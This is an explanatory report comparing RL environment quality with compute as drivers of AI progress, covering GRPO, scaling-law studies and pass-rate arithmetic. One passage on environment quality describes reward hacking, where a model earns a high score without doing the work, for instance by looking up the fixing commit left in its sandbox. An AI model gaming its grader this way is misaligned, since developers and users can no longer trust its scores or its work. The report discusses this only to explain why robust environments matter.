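# Reinforcement-learning environment quality versus compute as drivers of AI progress

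## What RL environments are and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by letting it try things, scoring the results, and making it more likely to do what scored well. The technique is older than large language models; DeepMind used it to build programs that mastered Go and chess. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in late 2024, developers have increasingly applied RL to language models, first to teach them mathematics and programming and then to teach them to operate websites, spreadsheets and office software. This training requires computing power ("compute") and settings for the model to practice in, called RL environments. A young industry of startups and data companies builds these environments for AI developers. Researchers and companies disagree about whether compute or environments contribute more to AI progress, and some of the companies have a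 commercial stake in the answer.

### How a model learns from an environment

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. In RL, which comes afterwards, the developer gives the model a task and the model attempts it many times. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader, usually a program, scores every rollout. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to make the choices in the higher-scoring rollouts more likely. The process then repeats with other tasks.

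*Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how this works in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The model produces a group of answers to one question, from a few to several hundred, and each answer gets a reward. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO saves memory by dropping that network and comparing the answers within the group instead. But if all the answers in a group get the same reward, the algorithm has nothing to compare.

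RL is also a slow way to get information into a model. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that in pretraining the model has something to learn from at every token. In RL on tasks that a machine can check, it may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any result. The developer pays for all of those tokens even if the final score is wrong or uninformative.

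The standard example of a task is a bug in a software repository. Barber and Denain use it in an interview study published in January 2026 by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. The task specifies a commit, a saved state in the repository's history, at which some of the project's tests fail. The developer loads that state into a sandbox, often a software container that behaves like a small isolated computer, with an operating system, the project's files and the tools to read and change them. A prompt asks the model to fix the bug. The model opens files, looks for the faulty function, edits it, perhaps runs the tests and reads the error message, edits again, and eventually stops. The grader then runs the test suite. The rollout scores one if the tests that failed at the start now pass and the tests that passed at the start still pass, and zero otherwise. Many copies of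 the sandbox can run side by side from the same commit, and the model will take a somewhat different path in each, so some rollouts end in a working fix and others in a broken program.

In this example, the environment is the sandbox, meaning the actions the model can take and everything that determines their effects. The task is the model's objective, together with a starting state and a grader, which here is the test suite. The number of tasks per environment varies a good deal by field. One imitation of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region from raw figures, whereas a coding environment often holds only one, because setting up another repository takes little work. Many mathematics problems need only an answer to check and no environment. When there is no exact check, as with advice or an essay, another language model can score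 the result against a written rubric.

People in the field use "environment" and "task" inconsistently. In the older RL literature, an environment includes the scoring rule and the range of starting states, and a task is one starting state. Barber and Denain found that some companies that build environments today use "environment" to mean a single container with a single task, while others use it to mean a collection of containers with many tasks. A developer that announces a thousand new environments may therefore have acquired a thousand small bug-fixing tasks or something far larger, and comparing such numbers across companies is nearly useless without the details.

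### What counts as compute

"Raw compute" is just as ambiguous. A developer can use more compute for pretraining and begin RL with a larger model. It can run RL for more steps, meaning more rounds of attempts and weight updates. Or it can take more rollouts per task within each round, which, as Patel and AJ note, requires more memory as well as more processing power.

The tasks limit each of these uses of compute in a different way. With a fixed set of tasks, more training steps bring the model back to problems it may already have learned to solve. More rollouts per task improve the odds of catching a rare success on a hard problem, but they don't correct a faulty grader. A larger model will probably solve more of the tasks from the start, so it has less to learn from tasks that were hard for a smaller model. The meaning of a finding that "compute stopped helping" therefore depends on which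 kind of compute the experimenters added.

Compute and environments are also hard to separate. In one RL stage for its Qwen model, Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 question-answer pairs, but they had to be new to the model, spread over many subfields, and as hard as the model could handle. Patel and AJ argue that finding such questions takes heavy filtering and repeated runs of the model, so even this small dataset required a lot of compute. They also expect developers to build simulations that each need tens or hundreds of processors to be realistic. Some of what a company records as compute spending may therefore have gone into better tasks.

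### What the people who build environments look for

Barber, a guest author, and Denain, of Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment startups, leading AI developers and smaller, newer developers. They interviewed nine on calls and nine in writing, and four other people only sanity-checked the findings. Barber and Denain asked what environments and tasks look like, how developers use them and what makes a good one. The main use by far was RL training. One startup employee estimated 10 to 20 times as many requests for it as for benchmarks, the standardized tests that developers use to compare models.

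The interviewees put resistance to reward hacking first among the qualities of a good environment. Reward hacking means that the model gets a high score without doing the work. In the repository example, a careless builder may leave the project's later history in the sandbox, where the model can look up the commit that fixed the bug. One researcher called robustness against such tricks the bare minimum, and a startup founder said reaching it takes many rounds of revision.

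They also wanted tasks of suitable difficulty. Several named a minimum of about 2 to 3% successful rollouts, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One reason is that a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. The other is that such a task may be impossible because its author made a mistake, and the builder cannot rule this out unless a person who has not seen the answer solves it.

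The collection of tasks should have a smooth spread of difficulty. One interviewee described a mixture in which the model currently never solves some tasks, solves others 5% of the time, and solves others 30% of the time. As training proceeds, the model starts to solve the tasks it never could before, and the developer can retire a task once the model succeeds on roughly 70% of attempts. Another researcher added that tasks should draw on common skills and resemble each other to some degree. This is in slight tension with the demand for diversity that Barber and Denain also stress, and it is unclear from the interviews how much tasks should overlap.

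These are practitioners' working opinions, and the study did not measure whether environments that meet the criteria produce better models. The 18 interviewees are anonymous, so readers cannot tell how many earn their living from environments and therefore have an interest in saying that quality is scarce. Still, some of the sharpest complaints came from people at the AI developers. One lab researcher said that builders tend to use AI to throw together buggy copies of websites, and that many useless environments exist as a result. Several interviewees said that management is harder than engineering, because a company can find experts to write tasks but then has to check their work and make sure they are not secretly handing it to a chatbot.

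### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Environments matter more than compute" can mean at least three things. The weak claim is that some RL compute is wasted unless the environments are good enough. Barber and Denain take this position, and hardly anyone in the debate rejects it. The middle claim is that an extra dollar currently buys more capability if spent on environments than on compute. The strong claim is that better environments will make AI progress faster than its existing trend.

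The weak claim is that extra spending on compute improves a model's capability less when the developer spends little on environments. The middle claim is that, at developers' current budgets, an extra dollar spent on environments improves capability more than an extra dollar spent on compute. The strong claim is that capability will grow faster from year to year than it has been growing.

Evidence for the weak claim may not support the middle claim. If an experiment finds that a bad grader ruins a training run, that establishes that graders matter, but not how much a better one would cost or what the same money would have bought in compute. The best-known economic argument in this area has the same gap. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that data and compute are complements, so a developer who spends heavily on one and skimps on the other wastes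 most of the money. The essay was written for Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments and sells them to AI developers, and it goes on to describe which suppliers will win the market. Its reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but complementarity applies to both inputs. In the extreme case, G depends only on whichever input is scarcer, whether that is chips or good environments, and a developer gains nothing from more of the other. The middle claim therefore requires evidence that today's developers are short of environments. The essay itself forecasts balance, with spending per task on both inputs rising in proportion.

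The strong claim does not follow from the middle one either. It holds that companies have so far scaled up RL with poor environments, and that capabilities will jump once they get good ones. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, rejects this claim on the grounds that companies have been improving their environments all along and that those improvements are already part of the trend. Yet the same post holds that heavy spending on environments is probably justified, perhaps within a factor of ten of what a developer spends on compute to train on each one. Environments can be an excellent buy even if progress continues at its usual pace, because that pace has always depended on companies finding the next excellent buy. Conversely, if somebody found a nearly free way to improve environments, progress might speed up even though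 the next dollar would still be better spent on compute.

Some of the disagreement is about how to account for progress. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) attributes progress to better algorithms and more training compute, with no separate category for environments. Many analysts also use "effective compute", the amount of compute an older method would need to match a new result. By that measure, a better set of tasks counts as more compute. The choice of baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and credited reasoning models, which developers train with RL. If a boom in environments only sustained the recent pace, it would count as a speed-up relative to the trend before reasoning models, but not relative to the trend since.

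The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that building environments is worth the trouble. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he observes that a supply chain now exists to teach models in advance how to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel, and he argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do. His objection is aimed mainly at people who expect human-like learners soon but are still enthusiastic about the current expansion of RL. It is much weaker against a developer who wants a model that can handle spreadsheets next year.

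### The argument from AlphaGo Zero

Mechanize also made an early, forceful case for environments in July 2025. In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) argued that AI had outgrown the cheap labeling work it used to rely on, and that good RL environments were now the bottleneck. For example, to train a model as an infrastructure engineer, they argued, a developer needs environments that test whether the systems the model builds keep running when a part fails, withstand attacks and cope with growing demand. Specialists would have to work on such environments full-time for months.

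Their historical evidence is a comparison of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. AlphaGo Zero used more training compute but could only play Go, while GPT-3 could write essays and code, translate, and do many other tasks. Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to what each system trained on. They warn that developers who scale up their models without improving their environments may soon find again that more compute alone doesn't produce broad abilities.

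The premise that AlphaGo Zero took more compute than GPT-3 is uncertain. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), which Besiroglu co-wrote, cites an estimate that GPT-3 took 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The estimate comes from *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (alexlyzhov, 2021), which puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. At least one other tally has AlphaGo Zero ahead. Such figures are rough, and OpenAI's earlier collection of them, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, was meant to be accurate only within a factor of two or three. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) places both systems above 10²³ operations, and it would be unwise to claim more than that. Mechanize's argument would still work if the two systems used similar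 amounts of compute, because their abilities are so different.

AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3 differed in aim, training method, model design and data, so we can't tell from comparing them how much the data contributed. DeepMind wanted the strongest possible Go player, and within three days of training AlphaGo Zero beat the version known as AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none. It learned by RL from games against itself, without any human games to copy. GPT-3 learned by predicting text that people had written.

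Go is also a strange example of a bad environment. The rules determine who has won, so the grader makes no mistakes, and a player facing a copy of itself always has an opponent of about the right strength. Patel and AJ cite Go and chess as good environments because the goal and the rules are so clear. Go does lack variety, and it does not resemble the work that people want done. The comparison therefore bears on the breadth and relevance of what a model practices, but not on the reliability of graders or the suitability of the difficulty level, which the interviewees in the Epoch AI study cared about most.

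GPT-3 did not learn in an RL environment. Its breadth came from existing text, most of it written for other purposes. This supports the value of broad data, but it hardly shows that environments specialists build by hand are worth their cost. Comparing the two systems gives some support to the weak claim, since a great deal of compute went into practicing one game and produced skill at one game. The comparison doesn't show what an additional dollar would buy today. Measuring that requires holding the tasks fixed while adding compute, or holding compute fixed while changing the tasks.

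## What more compute buys when the tasks stay the same

In October 2025, researchers at Meta and several universities published *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025), which they describe as the first large systematic study of how language models improve as RL compute grows. They kept the tasks the same and trained for longer. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour), and the longest single run took 100,000. DeepSeek used about as many hours as that longest run on RL for its R1-Zero model, on less powerful chips, which was under 4% of what it had used for pretraining.

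Most of the runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on Polaris-53K, a public set of about 53,000 mathematics problems. Khatri and colleagues held back 1,000 random problems to measure progress and trained on the rest. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. One pass through the problems took about 1,500 GPU-hours, so longer runs repeated problems. The main comparisons ran for 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly ten passes.

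### A curve that flattens

The pass rate on the held-back problems followed this formula:

R(C) − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid / C)^B)

C is the RL compute used so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate the model has reached by then. R₀ is the pass rate at the start, so the left side is the gain from training. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model approaches but never exceeds, however long the run. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. B controls how steeply the curve climbs.

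Suppose that 30% of attempts succeed at the start (R₀ = 0.30), that B = 1, and that the ceiling is A = 0.61, the value Khatri and colleagues found for their standard recipe. The model scores 0.455 at Cmid, 0.58 at 10 times that compute, and 0.61 at 100 times that compute. The first tenfold increase adds nearly 13 percentage points, and the second adds between two and three.

The measured curve bends even more sharply, with a fitted B of 1.92 and a Cmid of about 2,500 GPU-hours for the standard recipe. The table below uses the same made-up starting score for both values of B.

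| RL compute | Score if B = 1 | Score if B = 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth of Cmid | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Cmid | 0.455 | 0.455 |
| Ten times Cmid | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| A hundred times Cmid | 0.61 | 0.61 |

If the curve holds that far, increasing compute on these problems from 25,000 to 250,000 GPU-hours would raise the pass rate by less than half a percentage point.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run, and the remaining 50,000 followed it closely, leveling off near 0.65. Fitting a power law to the same data, as researchers usually do for pretraining, instead gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. Three runs of the standard recipe had ceilings within about 0.02 of each other, so differences smaller than that mean little.

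### What raised the ceiling

The ceiling depended on several things besides the tasks, including model size. Llama 4 Scout, a larger Meta model, had a fitted ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of about 14,000 raised the ceiling from 0.61 to 0.645, and so did training on larger batches of attempts. Both changes slowed the climb, with Cmid rising from about 2,500 to about 11,000 GPU-hours. A developer can therefore still raise the ceiling by using extra compute for a larger model, longer attempts or bigger batches, rather than for more passes over the same problems.

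Other improvements take very little extra compute. Replacing DAPO, a common loss function (the formula that turns scores into weight updates), with either of two newer ones raised the ceiling by a large margin. Higher numerical precision also helped. During RL, some processors generate the attempts and others update the weights. The two groups run different software, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the update rule relies on the ratio between those probabilities. Computing the model's last layer at higher precision reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Rounding error had made the first run level off at 0.52, though a developer could easily have blamed the mathematics problems.

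These effects were smaller when the rest of the recipe was good. Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid one choice at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. All the variants, including those with the old loss function and the lower precision, reached about the same ceiling and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. So the jump from 0.52 to 0.61 is the fix's effect on a weaker recipe. With the larger Scout model, however, higher precision helped even within ScaleRL.

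Khatri and colleagues conclude that several other popular techniques, including the curriculum (a rule for which tasks the model practices on and when), mainly affect training speed. This counts against part of the case for environment quality, because the builders and researchers whom Barber and Denain interviewed put great weight on matching tasks to the model's level. If such matching only makes training faster, a developer with compute to spare can skip it and reach the same score later.

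The evidence on this point is mixed, however. The ceiling also rose when the study's curriculum permanently removed each problem once the model could solve it at least 90% of the time. Discarding groups of attempts that all got the same score raised it too. The study tested only this narrow kind of matching, and did not compare good graders with bad ones or varied tasks with uniform ones.

### What the formula leaves out

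Khatri and colleagues say their formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data. It describes continued training on the same problems, so it cannot predict the effect of better ones. A developer who changed the problems would have to measure A, B and Cmid again. The 1,000 test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. Scores on a separate competition, AIME, also rose, but the study was not designed to measure how far the skill extends to other problems.

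Later papers have pointed to the same gap. *Learning from Less* (2026) notes that this work focuses mostly on compute and gives little attention to the composition of the data. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) objects that RL scaling laws take the starting model as given, even though pretraining may change the shape of the curve. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists the training data and the quality of the grader among the factors that can raise or lower the ceiling. That is a plausible reading of the wider literature, but the experiments behind the curve do not test it.

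### How often a model can reuse a problem

A second large study varied the size of the model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applied RL to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the share of wrong answers on 500 held-back problems and found this relationship:

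log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

L is the share of wrong answers, C is compute and N is the number of parameters. E(N) sets the starting level for a model of that size, and k(N) is how efficiently the model learns. Each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. If k were 0.1, an error rate of 50% would fall to about 40% after the first tenfold increase and about 32% after the second.

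Larger models learned more efficiently, but the advantage grew only slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. At small budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one because it could train for more steps with the same compute. The same formula also fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, although they scored lower.

Under this formula, errors shrink indefinitely, whereas the curve from Khatri and colleagues levels off. Both can describe the same kind of run. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line against the logarithm of compute, and both matched the data almost perfectly. The plateau typically appears only late in training, after more compute than most researchers can afford. Predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, and less so in coding and planning. A forecast for a hundred times more compute therefore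 depends largely on which formula the forecaster chose.

In the Qwen2.5 study, Tan and colleagues tested data reuse by holding the total amount of practice constant and varying how many different problems it covered. For example, one pass through about 50,000 problems can be compared with 25 passes through about 2,000 of similar difficulty. The final error rate was not significantly worse with up to 25 repetitions. At 100 repetitions, the model overfitted, becoming attuned to the problems it had practiced on and doing worse on new ones.

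The result from Tan and colleagues counts against the argument that RL simply has too few tasks. In mathematics, at least, a developer seems able to use a problem a couple of dozen times before needing a new one. The result also suggests that repetition alone did not cause the ceiling in the 16,000-hour runs of Khatri and colleagues, which went through their problems only about ten times. But Tan and colleagues drew all their subsets from one carefully filtered collection, so their result concerns how many problems a developer needs and does not show that poor ones would have worked as well.

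### Changing the tasks and the compute together

Two studies from 2026 come closer to measuring how compute and tasks interact. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 GPU-hours to study how best to divide a fixed budget of rollouts. The budget is the number of problems per batch times the number of rollouts per problem times the number of weight updates.

As the compute budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem also rose, but only up to a limit. In one set of experiments on fairly easy mathematics problems, Cheng and colleagues tried as many as 2,048 rollouts per problem, but 512 remained the best choice. They argue that such a limit is inevitable while the model and the set of problems stay fixed, just as making a network larger eventually stops helping in ordinary machine learning without more data.

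They then changed the number of problems. With 6,000 problems, performance on new problems kept improving up to 512 rollouts per problem. With 500, performance peaked at 256 rollouts, and 512 made the model worse because it overfitted. This is direct, though small-scale, evidence that tasks and compute are complements, as Erdil and colleagues assumed in their essay for Mechanize. It also qualifies the reassuring result about reuse, since a set of problems that is large enough for one compute budget may be too small for a larger one.

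In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with models that operate a computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. They trained three copies of one model with the same settings, on 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of tasks in desktop software, the copy trained on 12,000 tasks pulled ahead early and stayed ahead. The other two leveled off closer to the initial score of 0.53.

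All three runs can be compared at the same number of training steps, so the advantage came from the tasks and not from longer training. Wang and colleagues say that more tasks raise the ceiling on performance. That may well be true, but the best run was still improving when it ended, so its ceiling is unknown. They also ran their largest experiments only once each because of the cost, so some of the improvement could be luck. The team, which included members of Alibaba's Qwen group, was presenting its own dataset.

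Extra tasks helped a lot here, whereas reusing mathematics problems did little harm, and the reason for the difference is unclear. Computer use may involve more varied work than mathematics, so a few hundred spreadsheet exercises may leave a model poorly prepared for a code editor. Alternatively, the smaller sets may have been repeated too many times. The experiment varied the number of tasks and did not separate these explanations.

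### Games that never run out of levels

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, examined compute in a setting where the supply of tasks has no practical limit. The researchers trained small game-playing networks, not language models, on the space shooter Starpilot and on Craftax, a survival game in which the player fights enemies and explores dungeons. Both games generate their levels automatically, so the situations keep changing while the rules stay fixed.

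Average game scores were a poor measure of progress because the points available don't rise smoothly with skill. Zheng and colleagues instead used Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. They had every pair of trained agents play the same set of levels, counted a win for whichever agent scored higher on each level, and calculated the ratings from the results.

Measured this way, performance rose linearly with the logarithm of compute. A tenfold increase in compute added about 240 rating points in Starpilot and 220 in Craftax, enough for the stronger agent to beat the weaker one on nearly four levels out of five. Zheng and colleagues then trained one agent for each game with 100 times the compute of the runs used to fit the line. Both agents scored about 80 points below the prediction. That is fairly accurate for such a large extrapolation, although a shortfall in both games could also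 be an early sign that gains are slowing. The Craftax agent scored 54.0% on the game's benchmark after playing 135 billion frames. The previous published best was 20.6%, from an agent that had played 4 billion frames.

More compute can keep improving an agent in an unchanged environment when the environment keeps producing new situations and the agent still has more to learn about the game. Elo ratings have no maximum, so progress looks more open-ended than it would with a pass rate, which can't exceed 100%. Elo also measures an agent only against the other agents in the comparison, so a gain of 240 points doesn't show how much more of the game the agent has mastered.

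Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue against expecting a scaling law for every environment. In one range of Craftax compute budgets, a larger network outperformed a smaller one, fell behind when both had three times as much compute, and led again at still higher budgets. They suspect a quirk of the game is the cause. The door to the dungeon is open from the start on the first level, whereas on later levels the player must defeat at least eight enemies to go on. Agents first learned to fight, then discovered that entering the dungeon earned more reward and stopped fighting. Replacing one skill with another needs little extra capacity, and a smaller network can play more frames with the same compute. If so, a small design decision changed how much the agents gained from compute. The study used only one training algorithm, and another might have handled the change better.

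### How slowly RL scales in leading models

Leading developers publish little about their own RL compute. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's charts to try to estimate how much additional RL compute improves a model's performance. The announcement of o1 included two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute. Inference compute is the computation a model uses while answering, and it grows as the model writes longer chains of reasoning. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but each axis appeared to span a factor of about 100.

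Over that span, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80% with more inference compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL compute. The RL line was roughly half as steep, which on a logarithmic scale means the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord therefore concluded that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more RL compute. A later OpenAI chart covering o1 and o3 was consistent with this estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold.

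Ord then translated this into generations of models. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute than the last. According to two earlier estimates, a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to match such a step. For RL, Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases from three to six, so one GPT-sized improvement would take roughly 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

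At first, developers could still scale up RL without adding much to total training compute, because RL used so little of it. If RL accounts for 1% of training compute, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had already reached that point. Ord expects most further gains from RL to depend on longer reasoning, which a developer pays for every time somebody uses the model. The Oxford repository lists his paper as not peer reviewed.

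Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that RL helps largely by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, but it doubts the 10,000-fold figure. The charts have few points and unlabeled axes, and a better algorithm can change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek's R1, although at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget. As for the cost of long reasoning, Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold per year.

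The million-fold figure is even less reliable, because it multiplies one rough exchange rate by another, and small errors in a slope become enormous over six tenfold increases. Ord also connects the poor scaling with how little information a model gets from each rollout. That could explain why RL needs so much compute, but a constant shortage of information would shift the whole line to the right without making it less steep. The slope falls only if learning becomes less efficient as training goes on, which could happen if attempts grow longer or if the model has already learned most of what it can from its tasks.

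OpenAI's charts also don't show how much more compute helps when the tasks stay the same. OpenAI has not disclosed whether o3 practiced on the same tasks as o1, so the combined line may reflect changes in both compute and tasks. Because RL compute cost so little in those early runs, developers may also have expanded it much faster than they improved their tasks. In that case, the line would understate how much compute can help when the supply of tasks keeps up with it. Epoch AI thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o3, largely through better and more varied tasks and environments, but it offers no measurement of this. To check, a developer would have to train the same model at several levels of compute, once on the old tasks and once on the new ones.

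## How task difficulty determines what a rollout teaches

How much a model learns from extra rollouts depends on how often it already succeeds at the task. It learns nothing from a GRPO group in which every attempt gets the same reward. A developer can use simple arithmetic to work out how often this happens, and how far buying more compute can make up for tasks that are too easy or too hard for the model.

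### Why a group needs both successes and failures

In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, the model makes G attempts at one task, and the grader gives them rewards r₁ to r_G. The algorithm then gives each attempt an advantage:

advantage of attempt i = rᵢ − m

Here m is the group's mean reward. The update makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. An advantage further from zero has a stronger effect.

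Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a task, with a reward of one for success and zero for failure. If two succeed, the mean reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage (its reward minus the mean) of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. The update multiplies each attempt's contribution by its advantage, so in both cases the task doesn't change the weights, except through an optional penalty for drifting away from the original model.

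The usual version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *Where Groups Split* (2026) points out that this does not help when every attempt in a group gets the same reward, because there are no differences to rescale.

How often does a group contain both outcomes? Let p be the model's pass rate on the task, and assume that the attempts are independent. All G attempts succeed with probability p^G, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^G. Whatever remains is the chance of a mixed group:

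P(mixed) = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts | 64 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |
| 2% | 15% | 28% | 73% |
| 5% | 34% | 56% | 96% |
| 30% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

A pass rate of 98% gives the same result as 2%, so a task the model has nearly mastered is as unproductive as one it can barely do. The formula applies to single tasks, so the average pass rate of a collection can mislead. If the model always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, the average is 50%, but no group contains both successes and failures.

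*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Baidu trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix software bugs, with 64 tasks per batch and eight attempts at each. In the ordinary run, only about 26 of the 64 groups of attempts included both successes and failures.

### What it costs to make up for bad matching

A developer can keep sampling a task until both outcomes have appeared. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how many rollouts this takes on average. With probability p the first attempt succeeds, and the model then needs 1/(1 − p) more attempts, on average, to produce a failure. With probability 1 − p the first attempt fails, and a success takes another 1/p attempts. Adding the two cases gives:

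expected rollouts = 1 / (p(1 − p)) − 1

This comes to three rollouts at a pass rate of 50%, 50 at 2%, and 1,000 at 0.1%. Compute can therefore substitute for well-matched tasks, but the amount needed rises quickly as the pass rate falls, and at a pass rate of exactly zero no amount is enough. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the problems at or near zero the "dead zone". On its set of hard problems, a model trained with ordinary GRPO could solve only about 35% within 16 attempts.

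A common remedy is dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* (2025) introduced. The algorithm discards every uniform group and draws new problems until mixed groups fill the batch. The researchers, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University among others, had noticed that their model always solved a growing share of problems during training, so fewer problems in each batch affected what it learned. Adding dynamic sampling raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of their changes. But they added it last, and it might have helped more or less in a different order.

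Dynamic sampling improves the batch, but the compute spent on discarded attempts is still lost. *DAPO* treats this loss as minor because the whole system often has to wait for a few very long answers anyway. *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, which proposes a rival method, counters that published training curves usually count only weight updates, and that there may be, for example, five times as many rounds of sampling.

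Filtering also changes which problems the model trains on. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that a fixed group size leads the algorithm to discard most hard problems, so training concentrates on those of medium difficulty. The paper proposes giving hard problems more rollouts instead.

*Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) concludes that, on hard problems, filtering out groups where every attempt failed teaches the model to avoid its past mistakes more than to repeat its rare successes. Nearly every correct attempt on such a problem is in a group that also contains failures, so filtering barely changes the average advantage of correct attempts. Most wrong attempts are in groups where everything failed, and their advantages are zero. Removing those groups makes the average push against the remaining wrong attempts much stronger. The paper may overstate the imbalance, since the positive and negative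 advantages within each remaining group still sum to zero.

### Which pass rates to aim for

The chance of a mixed group is highest at a pass rate of 50%. Zhu and colleagues show that three other measures of the signal also peak there. One is the number of pairs consisting of a success and a failure. Dynamic sampling keeps both a group of eight with one success and a group of eight with four, but the first contains seven such pairs and the second contains 16.

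To bring success rates closer to 50%, Zhu and colleagues started some attempts partway through the task. If only one or two of the eight attempts succeeded, they replayed the opening steps of a successful attempt and let the model continue from there. If six or seven succeeded, they replayed the opening of a failed attempt to make the task harder. A controller adjusted the length of the replayed part until about half of the new attempts succeeded, and the model learned only from the steps it generated after the replay.

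The number of mixed groups per batch rose from about 26 to 37. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from real software projects, the model matched the ordinary run's best score in half the time, and its own best score was 29.5%, compared with 27.4% for the ordinary run. A 32-billion-parameter model finished about 1.5 times as fast. Part of the time saved came from replaying steps instead of generating them again. Zhu and colleagues averaged over repeated evaluations, not repeated training runs, so luck may account for some of the difference.

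In a smaller test on mathematics, the full method made training 1.92 times as fast, but only 1.13 times as fast when the researchers stopped handicapping the easy problems. Much of the waste therefore came from tasks that had become too easy. The debate tends to focus on the need for harder tasks, so this is easy to overlook.

A 50% pass rate maximizes the signal from the rewards, but that does not necessarily make it the best curriculum. Zhu and colleagues make this distinction, and *PATS* (2026), which derives the same optimum, adds that the right thresholds for real tasks still have to be found by experiment. A rare success on a hard task may reveal an approach that the model almost never tries, while a success on a medium task may confirm something it already does half the time.

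The practitioners Barber and Denain interviewed accept pass rates from 2 or 3% up to about 70%, a much wider range than the theory recommends. The lower limit makes sense for a developer with plenty of compute. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of 64 rollouts contains both successes and failures 73% of the time and a group of 128 about 92% of the time, but a group of eight only 15%. How hard a task can be and still be useful for training therefore depends on the developer's compute budget.

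The upper limit needs another explanation, because at a 70% pass rate almost every group of 16 rollouts still contains both successes and failures. Developers may prefer to use their rollouts on tasks where the model has more room to improve. Retiring tasks so early could be a problem, though, if customers need a model that succeeds more than 99% of the time.

### How much information a rollout carries

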